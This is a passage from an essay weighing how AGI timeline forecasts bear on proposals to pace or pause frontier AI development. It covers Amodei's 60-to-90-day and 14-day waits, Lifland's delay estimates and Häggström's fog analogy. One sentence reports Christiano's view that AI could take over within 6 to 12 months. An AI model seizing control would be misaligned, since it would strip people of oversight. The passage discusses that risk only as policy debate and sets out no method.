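In another essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that current trends will probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if they last only another year or two. His complaint about slow institutions depends heavily on this forecast. A law that takes ten years to pass would be dangerously late if such AI arrives in two years, but could be ready in time if it arrives in thirty.

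An open letter on pacing the frontier made a more limited request, which Mowshowitz describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. He reports that people then argued about when a slowdown would be prudent and whether preparing for one made sense. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could support preparing now if they think agreements between rival companies and countries take decades to arrange, but they would have less reason to support an immediate slowdown.

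In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a takeoff, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Amodei supports other measures that might add to the delay. However, five months is less than half of the shorter period he asked for in September.

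Whether five months matters depends on how much time remains. It adds a quarter to the time available for someone who expects AI to automate white-collar work in 20 months, but less than 2% for someone who expects that in 25 years.

Lifland doesn't think that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, and believes that companies can build AI safely. They disagree mostly about how long alignment will take and what China would do, but Lifland's demand to pause *now* also depends on when AGI will arrive. If AGI were certain not to arrive before 2060, governments would already have the many years he wants and could negotiate without a pause.

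The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an even more urgent warning in November. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If AGI is decades away, the warning is wrong, but his condition for resuming development could still be sound.

Olle Häggström tried to make the case for stopping AI development without saying when the danger will arrive. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he repeats his comparison of AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h isn't enough and the only safe choice is to stop, because the driver can't see the edge. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that the offer was closer to slowing to 85 km/h.

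The driver in Häggström's analogy, travelling through fog, needs to know that a canyon is nearby but not exactly where its edge is. Someone who is sure that AGI is fifty years away thinks the car is still hundreds of kilometres from the edge, so driving on carries little risk. Häggström would have to persuade them that they can't be so sure. For that he needs to show only a modest probability that AGI is close, and this claim would still be defensible if 2027 passed without AGI.
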